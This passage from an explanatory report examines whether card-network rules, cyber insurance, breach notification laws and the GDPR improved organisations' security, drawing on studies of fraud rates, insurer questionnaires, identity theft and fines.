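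One explanation for the rebound is that criminals found a way round the chip. They copy the stripe onto a fake card and damage its chip so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuer generally pays for this fraud, so a merchant with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the card.

Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, reports that the fraud rate was 8.0 basis points in 2023. It was only 2.2 on the smaller networks that grew out of cash machines and traditionally ask for a PIN. Many countries paired the chip with a PIN, which also stops a thief from using a stolen card. The large American networks asked for a signature instead, and dropped that requirement in 2018. Their rate of fraud with lost or stolen debit cards rose from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.8 in 2023. The liability shift got merchants to buy chip terminals, but it could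 not make up for weaknesses in the networks' design.

### Online fraud, and a legal requirement in Europe

Chips do not protect purchases made by typing a card number into a website. *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment* (King, 2019) found that fraud shifted towards such payments in countries that had adopted chips earlier. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell and remote fraud rose between 2015 and 2016. The Kansas City Fed's later work on debit cards found a gradual rise over a decade, with no immediate surge. Online fraud was already growing before 2015, so chips cannot account for all of the increase.

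The European Union's revised Payment Services Directive made strong customer authentication a legal requirement. A payer must normally give two of three kinds of proof: a password or other secret, a device such as a phone, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The rule took effect in September 2019, though regulators gave online shops more time. It exempts some small and low-risk payments.

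According to The Paypers, fraud made up 0.031% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. The rate was lower on payments that used strong authentication, and much higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule requiring it may not apply. Payments to distant sellers may be riskier anyway, but payments exempt from the rule are supposed to be the safe ones, so strong authentication probably provides some protection.

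Hayashi calculates that remote card fraud in the EEA was 10.3 basis points in 2023, compared with 19.2 in Australia and a still higher rate on American debit cards. Europe's strong authentication law cannot explain the whole difference, because Europe also had far less in-person fraud, at 0.7 basis points against 14.2 on the large American networks. Strong authentication can also be introduced without a statute, as Australia's payments association did through an industry code.

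Criminals adapted in Europe too. In its *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), the European Banking Authority, which helped to write the detailed rules, concludes that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that criminals increasingly trick people into making payments themselves. According to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, card fraud rose 4% to €1.3 billion in 2024, while fraudulent bank transfers rose 24% to €2.5 billion. The law firm adds that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions.

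### States that copied the standard

Three American states wrote parts of the industry's rules into law, starting with Minnesota in May 2007. According to InfoLawGroup's *Minnesota's "Plastic Card Security Act"* (2007), the law bans keeping certain card data for more than 48 hours and lets banks recover their costs from merchants that break the ban. Graves objected in *Minnesota's PCI Law* (2008) that the state had adopted only one part of the standard and given consumers no remedy. Others thought the law was redundant because contracts already required the same thing.

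Nevada went further by requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with all of PCI DSS from January 2010, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Nevada and New Hampshire Data Security and Privacy Laws Take Effect* (2010). Jones Day's *Nevada Imposes New Requirements for Credit Card Transactions and Data Transfers* (2009) explains that, in return, firms that complied were not liable for a breach unless they had been grossly negligent or had intentionally mishandled data.

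Washington followed in March 2010 with a law similar to Minnesota's. It protected firms that had passed an assessment in the year before a breach, and nobody could revoke the pass afterwards for this purpose. A company in Heartland's position could therefore have kept its protection even after Visa removed it from the list.

Lawyers have written a good deal about these statutes, but there seems to be no study of whether they reduced breaches or raised compliance. Any effect would be hard to isolate, because contracts already bound merchants in every state to the same standard.

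### Why the networks could enforce their rules

Federal law created part of the card industry's financial reason to act on security. A cardholder who promptly reports a lost debit card owes at most $50 of any fraudulent charges, and a similar cap applies to credit cards. Most of the fraud loss therefore stays within the payment system, where the networks can decide by contract whether the bank or the merchant bears it. Without the caps, banks could have left more of the loss with customers, and the networks would have had less reason to police merchants.

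Card fraud is also frequent and easy to count. Banks record disputed payments every day, and they can trace a theft to a particular shop when many stolen cards were last used there. Both the networks and outsiders could see within a few years whether chips were working.

The rules rely on the threat of exclusion, which works best on small merchants. Heartland remained a processor throughout its probation, and Electronic Payments International reported that its transaction volume in the first quarter of 2009 was 17.4% higher than a year before. Cutting off a company that served 250,000 merchants would also have hurt the networks and their customers.

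The networks also protect only data whose theft costs their members money. The thieves who robbed Target took the names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses of up to 70 million people. PCI DSS covers card data, so a firm could comply fully and still leave those records poorly guarded.

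## Have insurers raised security standards?

Insurers have a stronger reason than card networks, auditors or certifiers to care whether a customer's safeguards work, because they agree to bear the customer's losses. Card networks, by contrast, can push the cost of fraud on to merchants. Companies have sold cyber insurance, which covers losses from events such as data breaches and ransom demands, since the late 1990s. That is long enough to see whether insurers used their position to make customers more secure, but they publish little of the data needed to settle the question.

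### How an insurer can regulate

Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways liability insurers act like regulators, including pricing by risk, contract terms and advice on preventing losses. For example, if a chain of dental clinics wants cover against hackers, the insurer can charge less if the chain keeps good backups, or refuse to sell a policy until staff use two-factor authentication. During the year, it can scan the chain's internet-facing computers for known flaws and send a consultant to help fix them. After a break-in, it can investigate and refuse to pay if the chain lied on its application.

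Insurers can avoid a lot of checking because they can threaten to refuse claims. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain in their Cato Institute article that insurers often accept the answers on an application and look closely only at the few customers who later make a claim. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019) modelled this as a game in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*. A customer claims a discount for a safeguard it may or may not have, and after a breach the insurer decides whether to pay for an investigation. If the investigation exposes a lie, the insurer pays nothing for the breach.

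To illustrate the game with invented figures, suppose a breach costs $1 million and an investigation costs $50,000. Investigating is worthwhile only if the insurer believes that more than 5% of the customers who claimed the discount were lying. Now suppose the discount is worth $5,000 and a customer without the safeguard has a 2% chance of a breach. If the insurer investigated every claim, a liar would lose $20,000 on average, so the insurer must investigate at least a quarter of claims to make lying unprofitable for a risk-neutral customer. But when nearly everyone is honest, the insurer has little reason to investigate, and lying becomes profitable if the insurer stops investigating.

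### Does insurance make firms more careful overall?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue for insurers largely because insurers have better information than public inspectors or courts. Inspectors see a small sample of what firms do, and courts learn only what the parties to a lawsuit tell them. Insurers need information constantly to set prices, and once a customer has paid the premium, they gain from every loss they prevent. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to landfills to examine how they were built and tell operators what to change. Some of the best evidence comes from workers' compensation, where premiums based on each employer's injury record appear to have made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Sharkey reviewed the original article in *Insurance as Safety Regulator* (2012), welcoming the argument but noting that some of its claims "still await empirical testing".

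Trout takes the name "regulation thesis" for this view from two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who made the main case against it in 2022. They argue that most of what insurers do about moral hazard only limits damage that insurance itself causes. Suppose a firm would spend $100,000 a year on security without insurance and $60,000 with it, but the insurer's conditions raise that to $90,000. The firm is still less careful than if it had never bought a policy. In their view, an insurer regulates only if it gets the firm to spend more than $100,000, and many obstacles make that difficult.

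Trout accepts that test and models when an insurer could pass it. The $100,000 may have been too little to begin with, for example because a breach would mostly hurt the firm's customers, or because the firm could go bankrupt and leave victims unpaid. If the right amount for society is $200,000, insurance could raise spending towards it. If the right amount is $100,000, an insurer can at best undo the drop in spending that insurance itself causes. Whether insurers make an improvement where one is possible depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the market. Trout sees little potential in small accidents and in product accidents, where buyers can already punish a careless seller, and much more in catastrophes. Trout's employer, an AI insurer, would benefit if policymakers accepted the argument, though other organisations funded the research.

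Cyber insurance faced poor conditions by this test. Attackers change their methods to get round defences, so past losses are a weak guide to future losses, and many insurers have competed for the same customers.

Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, add a reason to expect little from insurers even in calmer conditions. A policy covers only some of the losses from an attack, so a safeguard usually benefits the customer more than the insurer. A sensible firm will already have bought any safeguard worth its cost, and an insurer has no reason to offer a discount larger than its own saving. The main counterargument is that one firm's security protects others, including the insurer's other customers, much as hidden trackers protect car owners who have none. When Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters, none mentioned this benefit.

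### Inspections give way to questionnaires

Early cyber insurers had almost no data. Woods and Wolff, in *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer*, quote Ty Sagalow, who worked on an early policy at the American insurer AIG. His team treated an attack that took a website offline as if it were a fire. They asked some technology chiefs how long and how frequent such attacks might be, and ended up with "a complete guess".

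Yet these insurers inspected their customers closely. AIG gave a 25% discount to customers whose security the National Computer Security Association had audited and certified. Hiscox assessed applicants and their internet providers before issuing a policy. The broker InsureTrust had auditors test clients' networks and then told clients how to rebuild them. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best companies spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping clients avoid losses. This period comes closest to what Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, but insurers sold few policies, and nobody seems to have measured whether their customers suffered fewer attacks.

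Demand for cyber insurance grew after American states began to require firms to tell people when their personal data leaked. By 2007 more than half the states had such a law, and a firm that suffered a breach had to pay for notification and often faced a lawsuit. Large firms with many card or customer records bought most of the cover, sometimes by combining policies from several insurers. Target had assembled $100 million of cover this way before its 2013 breach, and other insurers had turned it away when it sought more. The breach reportedly cost more than twice that amount, so Target still had a lot to lose from poor security.

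Cyber insurance was very profitable. Woods and Wolff cite a report by the broker Aon which found that the typical American cyber insurer had a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 35% in 2018, compared with 62% for property and casualty insurance. New insurers entered the market, prices fell, and customers could choose the policy with the shortest questionnaire and the fewest required safeguards. Brokers helped them do this, partly because a broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium. A broker therefore earns more by negotiating wider cover with fewer obligations than by getting the client a discount for accepting more obligations.

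*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a focus group with 12 people who worked in the British industry. They said insurers met the security chiefs of large clients and read detailed reports. Insurers often judged small firms on the application form alone, because these firms were too numerous and would see close scrutiny as an obstacle. According to one claims specialist, a form with too many questions put customers off, while one with too few "comes back to bite you". Participants said insurers would usually accept a customer unless the risk was clearly unacceptable. The group was too small to represent the whole industry, but its account of competition matches what other interviewers heard.

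### What the forms asked and what the discounts rewarded

The best evidence on pricing comes from Romanosky and colleagues' analysis of 235 documents that insurers had to file with American regulators. Woods and Moore report that 45% of the pricing formulas in these filings ignored security. The application forms collected only rudimentary information about customers' technology, and the policies changed little between 2007 and 2017. The filings partly support Schwarcz and Wolff's claim that most insurers set premiums by revenue or industry, though more than half the formulas took some account of security. Even then, an insurer that relied on customers' own answers could easily lower premiums for safeguards that did not exist.

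Of the nine British underwriters whom Panda and colleagues interviewed, eight assessed applicants with self-reported forms, seven telephoned them, three used external audits and only one used on-site audits. They decided discounts case by case, up to 25% of the premium. Underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market described less generous discounts to Woods and Moore. They judged a firm's security as a whole and could not price individual safeguards, and one said that good logs would not earn even a 10% discount. Woods worked on both studies and each involved nine underwriters, so the two may draw on the same interviews.

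Even a 25% discount is small beside the cost of most security controls, so it is unlikely to persuade a firm to install new ones. Woods and Moore compare insurers offering such discounts to a cinema that hopes cheap student tickets will encourage people to go to university. A premium that rises with revenue gives firms even less reason to be careful. A hospital group is not going to treat fewer patients to save on its cyber policy, so Trout's defence of such premiums, that they at least discourage firms from taking on more risk, is weak here.

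Two studies compared insurers' questions with published security standards. The first, by Woods and colleagues, covered 24 British and American forms from 2008 to 2016. Insurers asked mostly about safeguards against the losses they would have to pay for, such as malware protection, backups and encryption. They asked less about whether firms set up their systems securely or kept a list of their equipment.

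Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, examined 68 later forms from Britain, the United States and Australia, dated 2016 to 2023. The average form had 26 questions about security, but a few had fewer than five and one had 168. The forms covered the five Cyber Essentials controls fairly well. Firewalls appeared in 84% of forms, and user access, the least common of the five, appeared in 60%. Coverage of broader standards was patchy. Some 97% of forms had no question about how firms buy and develop software, and 96% had none that matched the recovery part of the cybersecurity framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Many of the forms that included questions about whether a firm could detect intruders had none about how well its system worked.

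Some of these gaps make sense, because insurers often arrange recovery services themselves and a form that covered a whole standard would be unusable. The method is also lenient, since it counted one question about firewalls as full coverage of that control. The larger problem is that insurers can ask about a control without making it a condition of cover, so an applicant may answer "no" to a question about patching and still be sold a policy.

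Once a firm had a policy, the contract gave it little reason to keep its security promises. Woods and Moore found that insurers excluded certain kinds of loss but rarely withdrew cover for poor security. The best-known exception was Cottage Health, an American hospital group. Its insurer refused to pay, alleging that the group had used factory-default settings and systems too old to get security patches, despite what its application said. Observers widely thought that Cottage Health should have negotiated the terms its insurer relied on out of the contract. Insurers also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because customers may leave an insurer known for refusing to pay.

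Some makers of security products offer warranties that pay out if the product fails to stop an attack. Woods and Wolff list more than 20, announced from 2014 onwards. Many cover only one type of attack, and many set detailed conditions on how customers must run their systems, of a kind that insurance policies lacked. A salesperson boasted to one of the researchers that the company had never paid out. Strict conditions reduce payouts but also make coverage worth less to the buyer, which helps explain why cyber insurers avoided such conditions.

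The card networks avoided this competition by writing one standard that they all enforced. Woods and Moore think insurers who did the same would probably break competition law. This may be less of an obstacle in the United States, where Trout notes that a federal act exempts insurers from much antitrust law, though not when they organise a boycott.

### Lawyers and the missing incident reports

Insurers had much more influence after an attack. They offered customers a panel of approved specialists and used their buying power to negotiate lower fees and monitor the quality of the work. All nine underwriters in Woods and Moore's study believed that these services reduced losses. Lawyers' fees were the most common cost in the 70 claims that Axon and colleagues analysed. Insurers had found that hiring a lawyer early was the best way to limit lawsuits, which were the main source of claims in the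 years when data breaches dominated the market.

Lawyers' secrecy about breaches has also kept information from insurers. A company sued over a breach may have to give its investigators' findings to the people suing it, unless legal privilege protects those findings. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place. In a 2023 article with Woods, based on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others, they found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and often refused to share written reports with insurers. Trout, who disagrees with them about much else, accepts that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from telling even the insured company what they found.

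An insurer that can't see incident reports can't learn from its own claims which safeguards would have prevented them. Lawyers for uninsured firms also want to keep these reports secret, so insurance did not create the practice. However, insurers paid for it and made it central to their response plans, which probably deprived them of the evidence they needed to price security properly.

### Ransomware

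From 2018, criminals increasingly used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Small companies with little customer data had been unlikely targets for a breach, but ransomware gangs attacked them too, and the ransoms kept rising. Most insurers had not expected this. Woods and Wolff's figures show the typical loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers rising from about a quarter of premiums in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2021. AIG's cyber claims exceeded the premiums it collected in both 2020 and 2021.

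Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Some also refused to cover firms that lacked multi-factor authentication, which makes stolen passwords harder to use, or endpoint detection. Endpoint detection software watches individual computers for signs of an intruder, which gives staff a chance to stop an attack before it spreads. Insurers chose these safeguards more by judgement than from statistics. One insurer told researchers that it had overhauled its approach to ransomware "from my understanding and not from real data".

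Insurers also changed how they gathered information. Technology start-ups that assess and sell policies on behalf of insurers asked for a firm's email domain and scanned its systems from the internet. This approach suited small firms because they mostly buy the same standard products and are numerous enough to train a statistical model. Some insurers formed partnerships with cloud providers, which can see whether a customer has switched on multi-factor authentication. The early partnerships were narrow, and Google's was at first open only to American customers with revenues between $500 million and $5 billion.

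Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that large ransomware losses gave insurers that understood security an opening to price risk accurately and push customers towards better practice. For two decades, these insurers had been unable to use their knowledge because customers and brokers sought out the insurers with the lowest standards and prices.

There is only weak evidence that this worked. One start-up said that warning customers about weaknesses that ransomware gangs were using had cut its ransomware claims by 65% between April and September 2020. That figure is self-reported, covers only six months and has no published comparison group. The typical loss ratio among the large insurers also fell back to about a half in 2022. But a loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so a 50% rise in prices alone would take it from three-quarters to a half. Woods and Wolff also suggest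 that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the gangs, and consider it too early to credit the insurers.

Insurance may even have helped ransomware gangs. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that the ransoms insurers pay finance more attacks, which increase demand for insurance, and that insurers as a group can profit from a riskier world. Adriko and Nurse cite Mott and colleagues, who think insurers have little practical power to speed or slow the growth of ransomware. Neither side has good figures on how often uninsured victims pay, which are needed to judge how much difference insurance makes.

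### What happened when prices fell

Prices began to fall again in 2023, which tested Woods's argument. If insurers had made demands only because customers were desperate for cover, competition should have led them to relax those demands, as it had after the early 2000s.

Some of insurers' demands appear to have survived. The consensus on multi-factor authentication that Trout described in January 2026 also covers endpoint detection. Trout has an interest in a favourable account, but sceptics also say that many insurers ask for common controls. Insurers can easily keep a short list of requirements like these. Most customers who installed a second login factor in 2021 still have it, so insurers don't lose their business by requiring it.

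Competition seems to have done more damage to insurers' checks on their customers. Some insurers now scan customers continuously, but Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025 that many still relied on questionnaires because brokers and clients wanted assessments to stay light. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) found that most policies did more to encourage firms to manage the consequences of an attack than to encourage good security beforehand. This evidence is testimony from people who follow the market. Nobody appears to have counted how many insurers dropped or softened a requirement after 2023, and the newest forms that Adriko and Nurse examined date from the start of that year.

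Recent research shows that insurers still have much to learn about pricing cyber risk. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) still treats industry and revenue as the conventional pricing factors. It combines public incident records with a technology company's data on individual organisations, and identifies several features that insurers could use to set prices. However, public records omit incidents that firms kept quiet, so the features may partly predict which firms' incidents become public.

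Insurers also need to know which safeguards work, and the evidence remains thin. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined 45 incidents and found that encryption, backups, written policies, staff training, and logging and monitoring often helped alongside the British scheme's own controls. Encryption played a part in nine of the 45. The findings support asking about encryption and backups, as insurers always have, but 45 incidents are far too few to show which measure deserves a larger discount.

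### Did underwriters decide how companies protect themselves?

The strongest claim for insurers comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress debated cybersecurity from the mid-1990s but passed only narrow laws. Meanwhile, CSIS says, cyber underwriters' demands determined companies' security practices, and their questionnaires became the standard security checklist of the 2010s.

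Yet CSIS also says that the market matured without a way to verify what customers told insurers, and that underwriters priced risk without pushing customers to reduce it. Both statements could be true if firms had faithfully followed the questionnaires' suggestions. The research makes that hard to believe for the 2010s, when the forms covered little, nearly half the pricing formulas left out security, and contracts seldom included penalties for neglecting it. During the same years, the card networks were imposing hundreds of detailed requirements on merchants, and large customers were asking suppliers for SOC 2 reports.

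The claim that insurers raised security standards has more support for the period after 2020, though only for a few safeguards. Insurers asked for multi-factor authentication when firms badly needed cover, and a firm that could not get a policy without it had a clear reason to install it. But the payment card security standard already required it for remote access to payment networks, some regulators demanded it, and ransomware attacks frightened companies into acting. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of insured firms with similar uninsured ones over those years, which would be needed to measure what insurers added.

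CSIS goes slightly too far in saying that underwriters never gained a way to see inside their customers' security, because the cloud partnerships give some insurers a partial view. External scans reveal less. They can find an unpatched server that faces the internet, but they can't show whether staff test the backups or whether alarms go unheeded, as they did at Target.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers' efforts to reduce customers' overall cyber risk were largely ineffective. The causes they give are well documented for the years before 2020, and two of them, missing data and uncertainty about which safeguards work, clearly persist. The conclusion itself is less certain, because no one has measured how many attacks insured firms would have suffered without insurance. The surge in ransomware claims shows that insurers failed to foresee a change in criminals' methods, but not that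 their customers were worse protected than other firms.

Woods's account of a turning point fits the evidence that insurers changed their own behaviour after their losses. It is still unclear whether customers became safer as a result. Insurers could answer much of this question because they hold firms' application answers and later claims. An independent researcher with access to both could check whether firms that met the new demands claimed less than similar firms that did not.

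Insurers also cannot impose security requirements on firms that buy no policy. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that most Fortune 500 companies have cyber insurance, while many small firms and local governments do not. Stricter requirements could widen this gap. Adriko and Nurse cite a warning from Mott and colleagues that they may leave many businesses unable to get cover, and those businesses probably include some of the least secure.

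## What did security and privacy laws change that markets had not?

Insurers, auditors and customers can react only to security failures they hear about. Until 2003, an American company whose customers' personal data was stolen could usually keep the theft secret. A California law that took effect on 1 July that year required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an intruder had probably obtained their unencrypted personal data. Every other state eventually passed a similar law. European lawmakers went further, imposing general duties to protect personal data and later adding security rules for essential networks and for products.

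### Why firms kept breaches quiet

Keeping a breach quiet usually made commercial sense, because a firm that announced one risked embarrassment and lawsuits, while most of the benefit went to the people who could then protect themselves.

An annual survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI gives a rough idea of how often firms kept breaches quiet. In 2002, about 90% of respondents had detected breaches but only 34% had reported them to the authorities, according to CBS News' *Many Hack Attacks Go Unreported*. The share that reported fell to 30% the next year, when the top two reasons for not reporting were bad publicity and the fear that competitors would take advantage, according to Fisher's (2003) *Attack Costs Down, Study Says*. By 2004 it was 20%, and 51% of the firms that did not report cited publicity (The Register, 2004). The trend may mean little, because the respondents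 were self-selected security professionals and the question was about telling the police rather than customers, but the reluctance to report was clear every year.

ChoicePoint, which sold personal records to other businesses, had similar breaches before and after the California law. In the first, fraudsters with fake licences opened an account and bought details of at least 7,000 people. Federal officials arrested two of them in 2002, but the breach received no public attention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChoicePoint Had Earlier Data Leak*. In the second, another fake business obtained as many as 145,000 records. ChoicePoint at first notified only the 35,000 Californians among the victims, because no other state required notice, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005). It notified the other 110,000 after officials elsewhere protested.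 ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case* adds that the company had counted only records taken since 1 July 2003, the day the law took effect.

The second theft was much larger and might have become public even without the law. But the company and the method were much the same, and the law is the obvious difference between the two cases. Within days, a bill modelled on California's appeared in the legislature of Georgia, ChoicePoint's home state. Such laws took effect in eight states in 2005 and in 19 in 2006.

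### Did notification reduce identity theft?

Notification can reduce identity theft, in which a criminal uses someone else's personal details for gain, in two ways. People who receive a letter can close accounts or freeze their credit files, and firms that dread sending letters may guard the data better. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated the combined effect by comparing states that adopted the laws at different times. They counted identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in each of the 50 states for every half-year from 2002 to 2009. In simplified form, their model is:

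log(complaints) = b × (law in force) + controls + state effect + period effect

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country at once. The coefficient b measures how complaints in a state changed after its law began, relative to states that had no law at the time. The controls included income, unemployment, other fraud complaints and laws that let consumers freeze their credit files.

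In the working paper, complaints fell by 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). Romanosky and colleagues' 2011 published version gives 6.1%. An earlier draft, with data only to 2007, gave 2%, according to the security writer Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on which years it covers.

The study tested whether states with more identity theft had legislated sooner, which would have confused cause and effect, and found no such pattern. The laws might also have made people more likely to complain, but controlling for newspaper coverage of identity theft did not change the result.

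The size of the effect is harder to believe. The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including cases that began with a lost wallet. If breaches cause about a third of cases, a 5.7% fall in the total means that the laws prevented about a sixth of the thefts that breaches caused. That is a large effect for letters that many people ignore. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the people the company notified took up free credit monitoring. Either firms improved their security considerably, or the estimate is too high. The estimate could also be biased downward, because national companies may have tightened their security in every state at once.

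The method also assumes that complaints in different states would have moved in parallel without the laws. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, found that this assumption did not hold in their data on breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017. They still found, using a different statistical model, that passing a law slightly reduced identity theft.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, asked which parts of the laws mattered. For each state he built a comparison out of a weighted mix of other states whose complaints had followed a similar path before the law. His estimates vary widely by provision:

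| Provision in the state's law | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Duty to notify when thieves take encrypted data and the key | −11.5% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for breaches the firm considers low-risk | +4.9% |

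These figures can't be added together, because each is based on a different group of states, and states may have adopted several provisions at once. They also all rely on the same FTC complaints. But the pattern makes sense. Regulators and credit agencies have staff who can act on a notice, which most consumers lack. Requiring firms to report trivial breaches may obscure the serious ones, which could explain the increase in the last row.

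### How the laws affected firms

Seven security officers told Berkeley researchers that notification duties had given them the authority to introduce new access controls, auditing and encryption. The study, quoted in Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), also found that some of them circulated reports of other companies' breaches to their staff as lessons. Seven interviews are a small sample, and the officers had an interest in laws that strengthened their position. A study of web servers, which measured conduct more directly, found that California's law had a small effect, causing firms based there to run server software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, mostly at larger firms.

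In theory, breach disclosure laws make firms improve their security because customers abandon those that suffer breaches. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested this in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, using one large bank's debit card transactions at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, learned in September 2014 that criminals had stolen 56 million card numbers. Customers of 188 of the stores could easily switch to the main competitor, Lowe's, which had a shop within three miles. The other 114 stores served as the comparison group. Sales at the two groups moved together after the news, and the researchers conclude that the laws may be ineffective.

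That conclusion goes too far. The margin of error on sales is wide enough to hide a fall of about a sixth, although the figures for store visits rule out a drop of more than about 5%. Cardholders also had little reason to punish the shop, because their banks covered the fraud. Firms can also fear the cost of notification letters, lawsuits and regulators. ChoicePoint incurred $26 million in fines and fees, according to Romanosky and colleagues. So customers' anger probably puts little pressure on firms, and the laws' modest benefits came mainly from other pressures.

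One change was that the laws made more information about breaches available. Bisogni and Asghari note that they gave rise to databases of breaches that researchers, insurers and security-rating companies could use. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, had listed 9,002 breaches by 2018. A customer choosing a payroll supplier could look up whether it had lost data before. The laws created demand for insurance and also gave insurers a record of how often breaches occurred.

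How much others learned depended on the details of the law. In states where the attorney general published the notices, the number of known breaches rose by about 28%. Laws without publication raised it by about 11%, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. By 2019 only 10 states published the details. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni analysed 445 notices from 2014, raised the question of underreporting, and called for stricter rules on what notices contain, because firms could play down the risk. Insurers also cannot learn from a typical notice which safeguards the firm had in place.

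### The GDPR

Breach laws in most American states set out what firms must do after they lose data. The EU's GDPR, which also helped to spread cloud audits, imposes duties before any loss occurs. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking account of the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data and regular testing, but sets no checklist. Each firm, whether a dentist's practice or a bank, must work out what is appropriate, and a regulator may later disagree.

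Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them too. Fines for failures of security or notification can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for violations of the regulation's basic principles.

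Authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). That total covers far more than security failures. Nine of the ten largest fines went to big technology companies, and the largest, €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, was for transferring data to the United States. Fines for weak security have been much smaller. British Airways paid £20 million in 2020 for a breach that exposed details of more than 400,000 people, though the British regulator had proposed £183 million.

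Firms do report breaches. The law firm counted 443 notifications a day in the year to January 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, though it had to extrapolate for countries with incomplete figures. The count doesn't show whether attacks increased or firms reported more honestly.

The best measurements of how the GDPR changed firms' behaviour concern their data use. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing. This probably helped security, since a firm that keeps less data has less to lose in a breach, although the study did not measure breaches. Demirer and colleagues also estimate that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for the average firm.

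Some effects of privacy law were surely unintended. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15% in the weeks after the GDPR took effect. They kept the largest suppliers, above all Google, so the market became more concentrated. The number of suppliers had recovered by the end of 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) attributed the exit of about a third of the apps in Google's store to the regulation, and found that new launches fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have handled data carelessly, but others would have become popular, and nobody can now tell which.

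EU governments now want to ease parts of the regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that firms report only breaches likely to cause a high risk to people, and that they have 96 hours to do so rather than 72. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' joint position on the package in October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they must now negotiate with the other EU institutions. No obligation had changed by 3 November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Kesari's estimates give the higher threshold some support, since reporting low-risk breaches had no measurable benefit in American states. His results also show that having a time limit helps, but not whether 72 hours is better than 96.

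### Practice followed more than the text of the law

Two countries with similar privacy laws can have very different privacy practices. *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), by the Berkeley law scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, reports interviews with corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Spain, France and Britain, conducted before the GDPR. All four European countries had comprehensive privacy laws and the United States had none, so the statutes alone would have suggested that the Europeans led.

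The strongest practices were in Germany and the United States, where privacy officers at leading firms had senior positions and took part in designing products. In Spain and France, privacy officers spent more of their time on registrations and other paperwork for the regulator. Britain fell in between. All four European countries applied the same EU directive, so the text of the law can't explain the differences among them.

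Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the American result partly to the FTC, which could act against any "unfair or deceptive" practice. Because nobody could say what that covered, firms hired experts to anticipate it. Breach notification laws also helped, because they turned technical failures into news that directors read. German law required many firms to appoint an independent data protection officer, and works councils, which represent employees, also took an interest in how firms used personal data.

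These findings count against a simple ranking of statute and markets. The American officers worked under the threat of public enforcement and mandatory disclosure, but markets and professional networks shaped the details of what firms did. The main weakness of the research is that the interviews covered firms chosen for their reputation for good privacy work, so they reveal much more about leading firms than ordinary ones. Officers may also have made their own programmes sound better than they were.

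### Rules for essential networks

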